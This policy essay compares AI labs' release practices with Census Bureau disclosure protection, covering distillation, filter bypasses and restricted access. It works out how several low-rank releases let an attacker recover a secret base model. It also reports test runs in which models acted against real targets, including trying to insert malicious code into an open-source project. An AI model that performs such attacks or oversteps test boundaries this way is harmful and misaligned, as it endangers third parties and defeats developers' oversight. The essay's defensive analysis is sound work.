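A lab could adopt most of the census agencies' practices with tools it already has. The main exception is the privacy-loss budget, which relies on a theorem for adding up the risk from the Census Bureau's tables. Labs have no such theorem for models.

### Attacking the family before adding to it

The Bureau learned how exposed its 2010 tables were by attacking them itself, years after publishing them. Abowd and colleagues compare this to a penetration test, in which an organisation tries to break into its own computers. They say an agency should test its protections while designing them and keep testing them afterwards, because new kinds of attack can make them less effective.

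A lab could run such a test before it publishes a model. Staff would run the known weight-recovery attack on the new candidate together with everything outsiders already have, including the earlier releases. They would then see how much of the dangerous capability they could restore by retraining or combining the models. They would learn more than an outsider could, because they have the real base model and can measure how close the recovered copy comes to it. Weight recovery is cheap to test, but a thorough capability test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss can be very expensive.

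Anthropic has simulated attempts to copy its own models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, says Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts of its own models' work. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the copier collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the copy improves on high-risk tests of coding, hacking or biology. It was testing two defences. One shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning. The other has a smaller model paraphrase what the main model writes between tool calls. With the defences on, the copies gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but the biology results were mixed.

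Anthropic has also automated part of its search for weaknesses. It set out to build a system that could find ways past its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, and it declared the goal met in October (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026).

These tests cover one model or one safeguard at a time. A family test would give the attacker several related models at once, just as the census attack combined individually harmless tables to reconstruct records. A failed attack would still rule out only the methods the lab tried. Abowd and colleagues point out that their reconstruction was not the most powerful possible, since it used only some of the tables and no statistical modelling.

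### Judging related models together

A reviewer of a model family has to ask both how dangerous the new model is and whether it makes any earlier model more dangerous. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, concentrates on the danger of each model. It requires a full risk assessment before a company puts a model on the market, but lets the company reuse any parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

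The final code also kept the drafts' lighter treatment of related models, under a broader name. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, writes template safety frameworks for companies. An early template has a section on "safely derived models", which METR (2025) renamed "similarly safe or safer models" after the final code came out. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company establishes similarity by comparing benchmark scores and features such as architecture, so the new model doesn't have to be derived from the old one.

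A company can skip some checks for a model that qualifies. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says the company need not have independent evaluators assess the model, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says it need not publish a summary of its safety report. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and protects Sonnet in a similar way, it can rely on its Opus work for Sonnet.

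Lighter treatment for a weaker model makes sense when the concern is capabilities, because a weaker model with the same safeguards will seldom be more dangerous than a stronger one. Meta used this reasoning when it inferred some of Muse Glimmer's risk ratings from those of its parent. But the reasoning fails for weight recovery. If a lab releases five low-rank versions of a secret base model, each might be as safe as the last and qualify for lighter treatment, yet the fifth could let an attacker compute the base. The shared architecture that helps a model qualify also lets an attacker line up its matrices with those of its siblings.

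Another part of the code might cover this case. It requires a company to reassess its safety framework if it has reason to believe that the safeguards on one of its models have become "materially less effective". A release that exposed the secret parent of earlier models would arguably trigger this requirement. But the company would have to notice the problem first, and the exemption gives it less reason to check for one.

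Anthropic comes closer to reviewing its models as a group. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; the July version was still current in December), it promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together if it can justify the grouping, but to avoid repetition, not to look for combined effects. Between reports, it must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed. A sibling no more capable than the others wouldn't trigger that requirement, even though an attacker needs such siblings to recover a base model. This gap in the policy matters little while Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own computers.

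Distillation gives Anthropic a more pressing reason to look at the whole family. According to ai.rud.is, the newer of Anthropic's two defences against copying applied only to its Fable 5 model in mid-July. So a copier could turn to a less protected Claude model, as Zhipu did.

### Protecting what someone could recover

In 2010 the Bureau had stricter rules for publishing records than tables, even though anyone could turn the tables into records. Abowd and colleagues conclude that for large statistical releases, "the format of the data publication is immaterial". They note that major textbooks still recommend separate methods for tables and records.

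Under this principle, a lab would protect each derived model according to what someone could recover from it. A four-bit copy of a dangerous model would need the same protection as the full-precision original. The lab would treat an open model that refuses dangerous requests as one that answers them, because further training can remove the refusals. The EU code applies some of this reasoning to testing. According to the Future of Life Institute, it says companies should give outside evaluators access to the versions of a model with the fewest safety measures.

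Anthropic's two strongest released models in the summer of 2026, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had the same weights. Their shared system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) describes them as two configurations of one model (Anthropic, 2026). Fable has broader filters and is generally available, while Mythos is open only to invited users. The separation works because Anthropic runs both models, so Fable's users can't remove its filters. Publishing Fable's weights would also make Mythos's weights public.

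The principle is hardest to apply when nobody knows what an attacker could recover, as with fully fine-tuned and distilled models. A lab that assumed the worst would have to treat every small student model as if it were the base and could release almost nothing, but if it waited for proof, the weights might already be public when the proof came. With distilled models, the lab can at least test capability directly by retraining the student on dangerous material and measuring what it learns.

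### Why a privacy-loss budget doesn't transfer

The Census Bureau can keep a privacy-loss budget because differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect any result, and the limits for separate releases add up. To keep a similar budget, a lab would need a limit on how much a secret model or a withheld skill can affect each release, and a way to add up those limits across releases.

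| What a budget needs | Census record | Base model's weights | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on how much the secret affects a release | Noise sets it | A useful release depends heavily on the weights | No known limit |
| A rule for combining releases | Privacy losses add up | Known only in special cases | None, because skills can overlap or combine |
| Assurance against future attacks | Follows from the definition | Tests against known attacks | Further training may restore or increase the skill |

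A lab could train a model under differential privacy by treating each document in its training data as a record. That would limit the effect of any one document, but a dangerous skill usually comes from many. If each document had a privacy loss of 0.01, a group of 10,000 would have a loss of up to 100. Those documents could then make some results e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely, so the guarantee would put no meaningful limit on their combined effect. Differential privacy is also designed to allow general findings, such as the link between smoking and cancer in Dwork's example. How to culture a pathogen is also general knowledge, so a model could still learn it even if its training fully satisfied the definition.

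Alternatively, the lab could treat the base model's complete weights as a single secret record. Differential privacy would then require each release to be almost equally likely whichever base the lab had started from. A release that met this condition with a small ε would contain almost no information about the base, so the lab would have gained nothing by deriving the release from it.

The lab might aim only to hide the exact weights, adding just enough noise to do so. But if each release has fresh noise, an attacker can average it away, as with Australia's TableBuilder. Averaging 16 releases cuts the typical error to a quarter. The attacker's copy of the base would then contain less noise than any of the releases, so if the releases still work well, the copy probably will too. Models also tolerate a good deal of inaccuracy in their weights, as Muse Glimmer's quantised copies show.

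Noise could still stop the attack in another way, by hiding the low-rank pattern that lets an attacker remove the fine-tuning. It would have to be strong. Suppose fine-tuning makes a rank-16 change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and moves a typical weight by c. If the change is spread evenly over its 16 components, each has a strength of

4,096c / √16 = 1,024c.

Random noise with standard deviation σ is spread over all 4,096 components, and the strongest of them has a strength of about

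2σ√4,096 = 128σ.

The noise reaches the strength of the fine-tuning only when σ is about 8c. The released model would then have to work despite random errors eight times as large as the lab's deliberate adjustments. If the lab added the same noise to every release, averaging wouldn't remove it, but the attacker could recover the noisy base exactly, and that copy would work about as well as the releases.

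The capabilities of two models can't simply be added together either. Suppose each model can answer 40 out of 100 questions about a dangerous subject. Someone with both can answer 40 if the models answer the same questions, and 80 if there is no overlap. The total could exceed 80 if one model can plan a solution that only the other can carry out. The two scores therefore don't determine the combined risk, or even set an upper limit on it.

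The entries in such a ledger would also become outdated. A model's capability score depends on how well the testers elicited the capability, and better training methods may raise it a year later. A differentially private table, by contrast, never becomes more revealing, whatever anyone later does with it. The lab would therefore have to retest old models, including ones it no longer offered.

Yang and colleagues mention games with several releases. These are a possible starting point, because a scheme might be secure for two releases but not for five. But the games don't include a rule for adding up risk, which a ledger needs.

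Without a rule for adding up risk across models, a lab can still keep a list of its models and revise its judgement with each new entry. Anthropic already does some of this. Its February 2026 Risk Report includes an appended list of all Claude models, sorted by release date. A pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) set conditions under which the same analysis would cover later models, and found that Opus 4.1 met them. According to Anthropic's list of its sections, the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 covers how the model changes the latest Risk Report's analysis. These practices keep the company's assessment up to date, but the Bureau's budget did more, because staff could use it to tell in advance that one more table would be too many.

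### Rules that a lab could state today

A lab can calculate how much each release reveals in one narrow case. Suppose it publishes several models, each made by merging a rank-16 update into the same secret base model, and an attacker knows the rank. Before the first release, the attacker knows none of the roughly 16.8 million numbers in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from the base.

| Merged versions published | Independent numbers still unknown in the matrix |
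|---|---|
| None | 16,777,216 |
| One | 130,816 |
| Two | 512 |
| Three | 0 |

With one release, the base could be that release minus any rank-16 matrix, and specifying such a matrix takes 130,816 independent numbers. With two, an attacker can subtract one release from the other to get a rank-32 matrix, the difference between the two changes. The attacker then has to split it into two rank-16 parts, and specifying a split takes 2 × 16² = 512 independent numbers. A third release leaves only one possible base. The calculation assumes that the changes don't overlap and that the lab publishes the exact weights. Real attacks have needed five to twelve releases.

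The first release reveals less than the table might suggest, because the unknown numbers affect the whole matrix and the attacker may not know any single weight exactly. After two releases, so few numbers remain unknown that an attacker might be able to search for values that make the model work well. A cautious lab would therefore publish at most one merged low-rank version of any base model it wanted to keep secret.

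Several other rules follow from attacks that researchers have already demonstrated, or from simple arithmetic:

- Versions that business partners publish count towards the limit, because an attacker doesn't care who released them.
- If a lab publishes a quantised copy of the base, or an average of the base and a public model, it should assume that it has published the base.
- A lab that wants several low-rank versions should make them all from an intermediate model that it would be willing to publish. The attack recovers the releases' latest common ancestor, so it would stop there.
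- Limits on how many answers one customer can collect should cover all the related models together. Someone who takes 9,000 transcripts from each of four siblings has 36,000.

To apply these rules, a lab has to know which of its models were derived from which, including models it has never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it trains many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. If two public models were derived from the same unreleased version, an attacker might be able to recover that version.

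The rules also leave large gaps. A lab could obey the low-rank limit by publishing ten full fine-tunes, but the only reason to think those are safe is that no attack on them is known. The limit also doesn't cover many model families, because frontier labs routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones for customers, according to Anthropic. And an intermediate model protects only the base model's weights. If the intermediate model still has the dangerous knowledge and has only been trained to refuse, an attacker can retrain any of the releases to get that knowledge without recovering the base.

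### Does counting matter if one release is enough?

That last problem leads to the main objection to keeping a ledger, which is that one derived model may already carry most of the danger. Suppose a secret base model scores 80 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the first release scores 76 after someone retrains it. Recovering the base model would add only four points. The lab's mistake would have been the first release, and keeping count of later releases would distract from that.

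The available evidence on capabilities mostly supports the objection. Refusals are easy to remove, and no experiment has shown that a group of related models is much more dangerous than its strongest member. A lab with limited time should therefore start by retraining its most capable release and measuring the result.

The objection is wrong about weights, because several low-rank releases can together reveal a base model that one release doesn't. Each extra release adds danger if the base is much better than the releases at something dangerous and retraining a release can't easily restore the difference. But low-rank fine-tuning rarely removes knowledge that thoroughly, so counting releases would probably rarely prevent serious harm. A lab might also count them to protect its investment.

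### Publishing the method of protection

Differential privacy doesn't depend on keeping the method secret, because an attacker who knows exactly how the Bureau generated its noise still doesn't know the random numbers. The Bureau could therefore publish the 2020 algorithm and its settings, whereas it has never published the swapping rate for 2010.

A lab could publish which models share a parent, how it made each one and what tests it ran, so that outsiders could check the models in combination. This kind of openness let Yang and colleagues find the flaw in TaylorMLP. Keeping the models' shared parentage secret wouldn't protect a lab much, because anyone who compares the published weights of several low-rank versions can tell which ones share a parent.

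An attacker who knows the blind spots of a filter or monitoring system can use them. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic omitted specific weaknesses in its monitoring from the public Risk Report to keep them out of search engines and training data. The report lists ten controls that protect the company's weights, but Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of them without saying which six. Anthropic's policy commits it to disclosing that each redaction exists and trying to give a brief reason. The policy also lets it withhold technical details of its models and training methods as trade secrets, which might include details an outsider would need for a family test.

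A lab could reasonably publish which models were derived from which, along with the general method, and disclose current weaknesses only to reviewers. It should be more suspicious of a protection that would fail if everyone knew how it worked, especially for open weights, because attackers have unlimited time to study them.

### Letting outsiders test a trial release

The Bureau built its demonstration files from 2010 data, and a lab could similarly test its release process on a base model that is already public. It would put that model through the steps it planned for the secret one, publish the resulting family and invite people to recover the base. Anyone could check an attempted recovery against the public model, and a successful attack would reveal no secrets.

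The results should apply fairly well to weight recovery, which depends mainly on the shapes of the matrices and the kind of fine-tuning. They would be much less informative about capabilities, because a weak public model might have no dangerous skills to recover, and a stronger model might respond differently to the same training.

Outsiders would therefore also need to test the real models before release. The EU code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions for similarly safe models and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Anthropic has a separate process in which outside experts receive an almost unredacted Risk Report and have 30 days to comment publicly. Its policy requires this review only if the report omits important information and covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research, though the trust that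 oversees Anthropic can also ask for one. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. Their assessment of Anthropic's reasoning is useful, but the policy doesn't give them the models to attack.

Testing powerful models with their safeguards off can itself cause harm. Unlike the Bureau's test files, which could mislead their users but not attack anyone, these models can attack real systems. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. ai.rud.is reports that the models acted against real targets in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and in the worst case a model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems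 because an outside evaluator had set up its test environment wrongly.

A test of weight recovery avoids this danger because the attacker can compare files without running the models. The lab would still have to keep the candidate weights in a secure place during the test, since they could leak if it sent copies to dozens of testers.

### Giving vetted users restricted access

The Bureau lets approved researchers use confidential records in secure data centres, and labs can make a similar arrangement for models they don't want to release widely. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. Anthropic's policy also allows exemptions for trusted users from the filters on chemical and biological questions.

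Checking outputs is harder for a lab than for a census bureau. Census staff can examine each of the few tables a researcher takes away, but a model's users keep every answer and might ask for thousands a day. A trusted user could also distill the model by training another one on its answers. Some misuse shows up only over many requests, which is one reason Anthropic wants to keep data on the use of its strongest models for 30 days. Customers who chose Anthropic because it would keep no data may object.

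The vetting can also fail. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that, from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models had access without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admitted that someone planning an attack could probably have been hired. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so nobody saw a warning during 133 million exchanges.

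Anthropic later had another of its models search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from safety testing. The company found no sign of worrying misuse in those 62. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the restrictions worked, because they weren't operating for eleven months. Separately, in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a software flaw and had access to Mythos Preview, then a restricted model, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

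The Bureau's research centres serve far fewer people, examine each project and are backed by criminal law. A lab could also limit access to a few carefully approved users, but this would exclude many people with good reasons to use the model. It can't copy the Bureau's monopoly, because another company may release a model with similar abilities, whereas nobody else holds the confidential census answers. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, a freely available Chinese model, is about as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, restricting Mythos keeps its abilities from far fewer people than the list of approved users suggests.

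## Which of the agencies' failures could labs repeat?

Computer scientists had worked out how to rebuild secret records from totals by 2003. The Census Bureau still published vulnerable tables from the 2010 census, because it trusted tables as a form of release and didn't try attacking them until years later. It also told users little about how it protected people's answers, which made it harder to persuade them to accept a better method, which the Bureau's parent department eventually banned. An AI lab could make all of these mistakes. It could correct some of them more easily than the Bureau could, but only while it keeps its models on its own computers.

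### Trusting a familiar form of release

The Bureau had much stricter rules for individual records than for tables, because it assumed that totals were safer. Cheaper computing and better commercial data gradually undermined that assumption. The tables changed little, so staff could have inspected a new one closely without finding anything wrong.

A lab might similarly assume that it can publish small distilled models because nobody has reported harm from its earlier ones. That evidence would be even weaker than the Bureau's, because census questions change little from one decade to the next, while each new small model may be distilled from a far more capable one.

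A lab that hosts its models gets some warning, because it can look for suspicious requests and outsiders report ways around its safeguards. Rebuilding census records on a private computer gives no such warning, and neither does retraining a downloaded model. A lack of reported misuse is therefore least reassuring for open weights, which a lab also can't withdraw.

### Testing after publication

By the time the Bureau attacked its 2010 tables, it could no longer protect the people in them. Anthropic could still add protection to Claude Fable 5 after releasing it on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private groups spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch. Amazon researchers still found a way to make Fable identify software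 vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Within three weeks, the company had trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic could do this because every request to Fable goes through its own computers. The company had said at launch that someone would probably find a more general way past its safeguards one day, and it planned to detect and stop attacks as they happened. That plan is sensible for a hosted model, but a lab that publishes weights has to finish its testing before release. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are published.

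The power to withdraw a model also has a drawback. When the US government restricted foreigners' access to Fable and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone, and Fable stayed off for nearly three weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

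### Hiding changes from users

The Bureau never published its swapping rate, so users of the 2010 tables couldn't tell how much it had altered them. It had some reason to keep the rate secret, since an attacker who knew it could better judge how far to trust a match. But the secrecy hurt the Bureau when it replaced swapping with noise. Users compared its test files with the 2010 tables, whose counts they thought were exact, and saw errors. The new protection looked like a pure loss because nobody had shown them the errors swapping had introduced. By the time Kenny and colleagues found that the two methods were about equally accurate, states had already drawn their districts.

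Bureau staff also made the trade-off harder to discuss. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, says they long presented the choice of ε as technical, although it was a policy decision about how much risk to accept. When Hart, who runs the Data Foundation, raised this at a meeting with the Bureau's leaders in August 2026, the chair, Michael Hawes, agreed that finding the right balance is "inherently a policy decision".

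Labs can also change a product in ways that users can't see. If a lab filters biology papers out of a model's training data without announcing it, a vaccine researcher may not be able to tell a deliberate gap from an ordinary mistake. OpenAI disclosed that it had reduced the biology data for gpt-oss, but disclosure of training data has become less common overall. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79.3 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in 2022 and 39 per cent in 2025.

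This secrecy does less damage than the Bureau's in one respect. A researcher can test a model on questions with known answers, whereas most census users have no independent count to check a table against.

Anthropic made Fable's main protection visible. When a filter blocks a request, the user sees a notice, and a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This is closer to suppression, where readers can see the blank cell, than to swapping. Census leaders made a similar argument for coarsening and suppression at the August meeting, saying that users can see the effects and allow for them.

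Visible protections still annoy people. Many users complained that Fable's filters were too broad, and the new filter blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. Those users can switch to another company's model, which gives the lab a commercial reason to relax its filters. People who used census data had no other source of block-level counts, so they complained to the Bureau, the courts and politicians. A lab could avoid part of the Bureau's mistake by publishing how often its old and new filters block harmless requests and how many attacks each one stops.

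### Different duties and different victims

The Census Bureau has a legal duty to protect people's answers and a mandate to publish useful statistics, so it can't protect privacy by publishing nothing. It also makes no profit from publishing more. A lab usually has no legal duty to release a model's weights or to keep them secret. Releasing them can attract developers and weaken competitors, while withholding them lets the lab charge for access.

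A lab can have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold a model's weights, and outsiders often can't tell which settled the decision. A company that sells access to its best model has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger of publishing the weights. It might also benefit from regulation that a smaller competitor couldn't afford to follow. AEI, a free-market think tank, warns that government licensing could turn into a "competitive moat" for established companies. The danger may still be real, but a lab's own description of it isn't enough evidence. A lab's assurances that its open model is safe deserve the same suspicion, because a lab that wants developers to adopt the model has a reason to play down the harm they could do with it.

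A census breach harms the people in the records, whom federal law requires to answer the census. The Bureau has a practical reason to protect them as well as a legal one, because people who don't trust it may refuse to answer or give false information. Misuse of a model can harm anyone, including people who have never heard of the lab. The lab's customers might bear very little of the harm, so they may put little pressure on the lab to prevent misuse.

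The Census Bureau could estimate how many people were most at risk (3.4 million), but nobody can make a comparable estimate for a biological attack. Such an attack could do much more harm than revealing someone's race or age, so labs can justify more caution on weaker evidence. But the danger is also easy to exaggerate, because nobody can check a lab's claims against a count.

### The case for open weights

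Withholding weights also harms people, although they are harder to see. Just Security, a forum on law and national security, points out that most universities, start-ups and governments will never be able to afford building a leading model from scratch. With an open model, they can adapt it to a local language or legal system without depending on an expensive service that someone else controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also credits open models with enabling important research.

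Horwitz and colleagues could measure how closely they had rebuilt the weights of Mistral and Stable Diffusion only because the real weights were public. If every lab kept its weights secret, the labs themselves would have to find most of the weaknesses that allow this kind of recovery, and the public would have to trust their results.

Longpre and colleagues provide some evidence on competition. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40 and 60 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face. Concentration fell sharply after Stable Diffusion was released and hobbyists and online communities began to build on it. The study also found signs that the market might be concentrating again around two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Qwen. Downloads measure competition only among open models, so they don't show how many customers left closed ones.

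Chinese models also complicate the safety argument for withholding. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads and American ones 15.8 per cent. Just Security argues that restricting American open models would send users to Chinese ones without slowing China down. This argument is persuasive for abilities that Chinese open models already have, but weaker for an ability that no public model has yet, because releasing the first model with it would still make a large difference.

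Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favours a mix of open and closed models, partly so that defensive tools can spread widely. Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban on open models, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks, as closed-model developers should. That is the better position. The benefits of openness come mostly from giving people a good model to study and adapt, which doesn't require a lab to publish several low-rank versions of a dangerous base model that it keeps secret. If the base model is harmless, the lab can publish it too, leaving no secret weights to recover.

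### Proving a danger without spreading it

The Bureau could prove its tables were vulnerable without exposing anyone, by publishing how many blocks had only one possible reconstruction. A lab that believes its base model could help someone make a biological weapon can't publish the model's best answers as proof. It can publish test scores, but outsiders may reasonably ask whether a high score means the model would help a real attacker.

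The dispute over Fable shows what can happen when evidence stays private. The government restricted the model without giving Anthropic specific details of its concern in writing, and Anthropic at first received only verbal evidence. After studying the Amazon report, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so someone with access to the report could repeat the comparison.

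Anthropic has since proposed scoring such bypasses on four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A common scale would let a company describe how serious a weakness is without publishing the prompts, though someone independent would still have to check the score. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

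Weight recovery is much easier to demonstrate safely, using a trial family of models made from a public base model. The result would be hard to dismiss as marketing.

### Who can overrule a lab?

On 4 June 2026, the Commerce Department banned the use of noise to protect census data, the method the Census Bureau's statisticians preferred. Eight days later, it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos, a restriction the company considered unnecessary. The department did not seek public comment on either decision. Anthropic had to comply at once, whereas the Bureau is changing its products gradually.

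President Trump had set out a gentler approach on 2 June. In an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology might not qualify. The order expressly doesn't authorise a mandatory licence for releasing models.

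The Commerce Department used a different power on 12 June. Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it cut off access for everyone. According to S&P Global (2026), the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't have to. In a letter, House members had already asked who in the administration could restore access and whether other developers would receive similar letters (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

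The legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule for foreigners inside the United States covers the "release" of technology, which normally means handing over something like source code. People who use a hosted model never see its weights. The government could reply that users can copy the model's abilities through distillation, but under its own rules, potential access to technology alone isn't a release.

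Giving a foreigner the weights would probably count as an export. But the rules exempt widely available software, and in May 2025 the administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights. The government may therefore have its strongest legal case before a lab publishes the weights, and very little power afterwards. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, adds that courts might treat weights as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

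On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos again, and it lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic had promised, possibly in return, to work with the government on standards and releases for the two models. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a general launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product will hesitate to refuse a request. The think tank often criticises Trump, but the sequence of events supports its argument.

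Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* mentions the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic for trying to limit military uses of Claude. The two sides did disagree over those limits, but that doesn't prove the motive. Public rules would make such suspicions easier to test. The administration has kept its framework secret, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling" in an interview with Fortune (2026). In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

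A lab has more ways to resist political pressure than a statistical agency. It can sue, lobby Congress or raise free-speech objections, whereas the Bureau has to follow its department's orders. But a lab that complies with a voluntary framework can't be sure the next administration will keep that framework. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to pass a law that would let the government block dangerous models under clear rules. A law would be harder to reverse than an order or a private letter, but it couldn't bring back weights that a lab had already published under a more relaxed government.

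### Does any rule add up the releases?

The newest American commitments come from an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with Trump in September. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the White House published the companies' deadlines (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

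| US measure in 2026 | What it applies to | Combined risk from related releases |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Any model above a classified threshold for hacking ability | No mention |
| Commerce Department letter | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by name | Covered both versions of one model, but set no general rule |
| Unpublished federal framework | Reportedly, the most capable closed models with national security risks | Unknown, but reportedly leaves out open models |
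| September accord | The six companies that signed | No mention in the published deadlines |

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the framework, that it excludes open models. This exclusion matters most for release families. It resembles the Bureau's old distinction between records and tables because it sorts models by how they are released rather than by what someone could recover from them. Several low-rank versions of a secret base model could fall outside the framework both because they are open and because each is too weak to count as state of the art, even if together they exposed a base model that would have qualified.

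Anthropic's promise of early government access has a similar gap, since it covers only models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. The company's proposed scale for bypasses gives a low score to any that add little to what existing tools can do. But each new model becomes one of those tools, so the scale could miss the gradual build-up that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

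The easiest fix is for a company to ask the accord's auditors to examine its models together, because that wouldn't require waiting for a new law. The auditors would need a list of which models share a parent, including unreleased parents. Meta would be a useful first case, since it signed the accord and publishes weights derived from closed models.

The Census Bureau may soon have the same gap in its reviews. According to Hart, its leaders haven't said how they will assess disclosure risk now that they can't rely on formal privacy accounting. They still allow random rounding outside the 2030 census, but staff must approve it one product at a time. If the bureau reviews everything that way, it could again approve many tables that are dangerous in combination, even though each is safe on its own.
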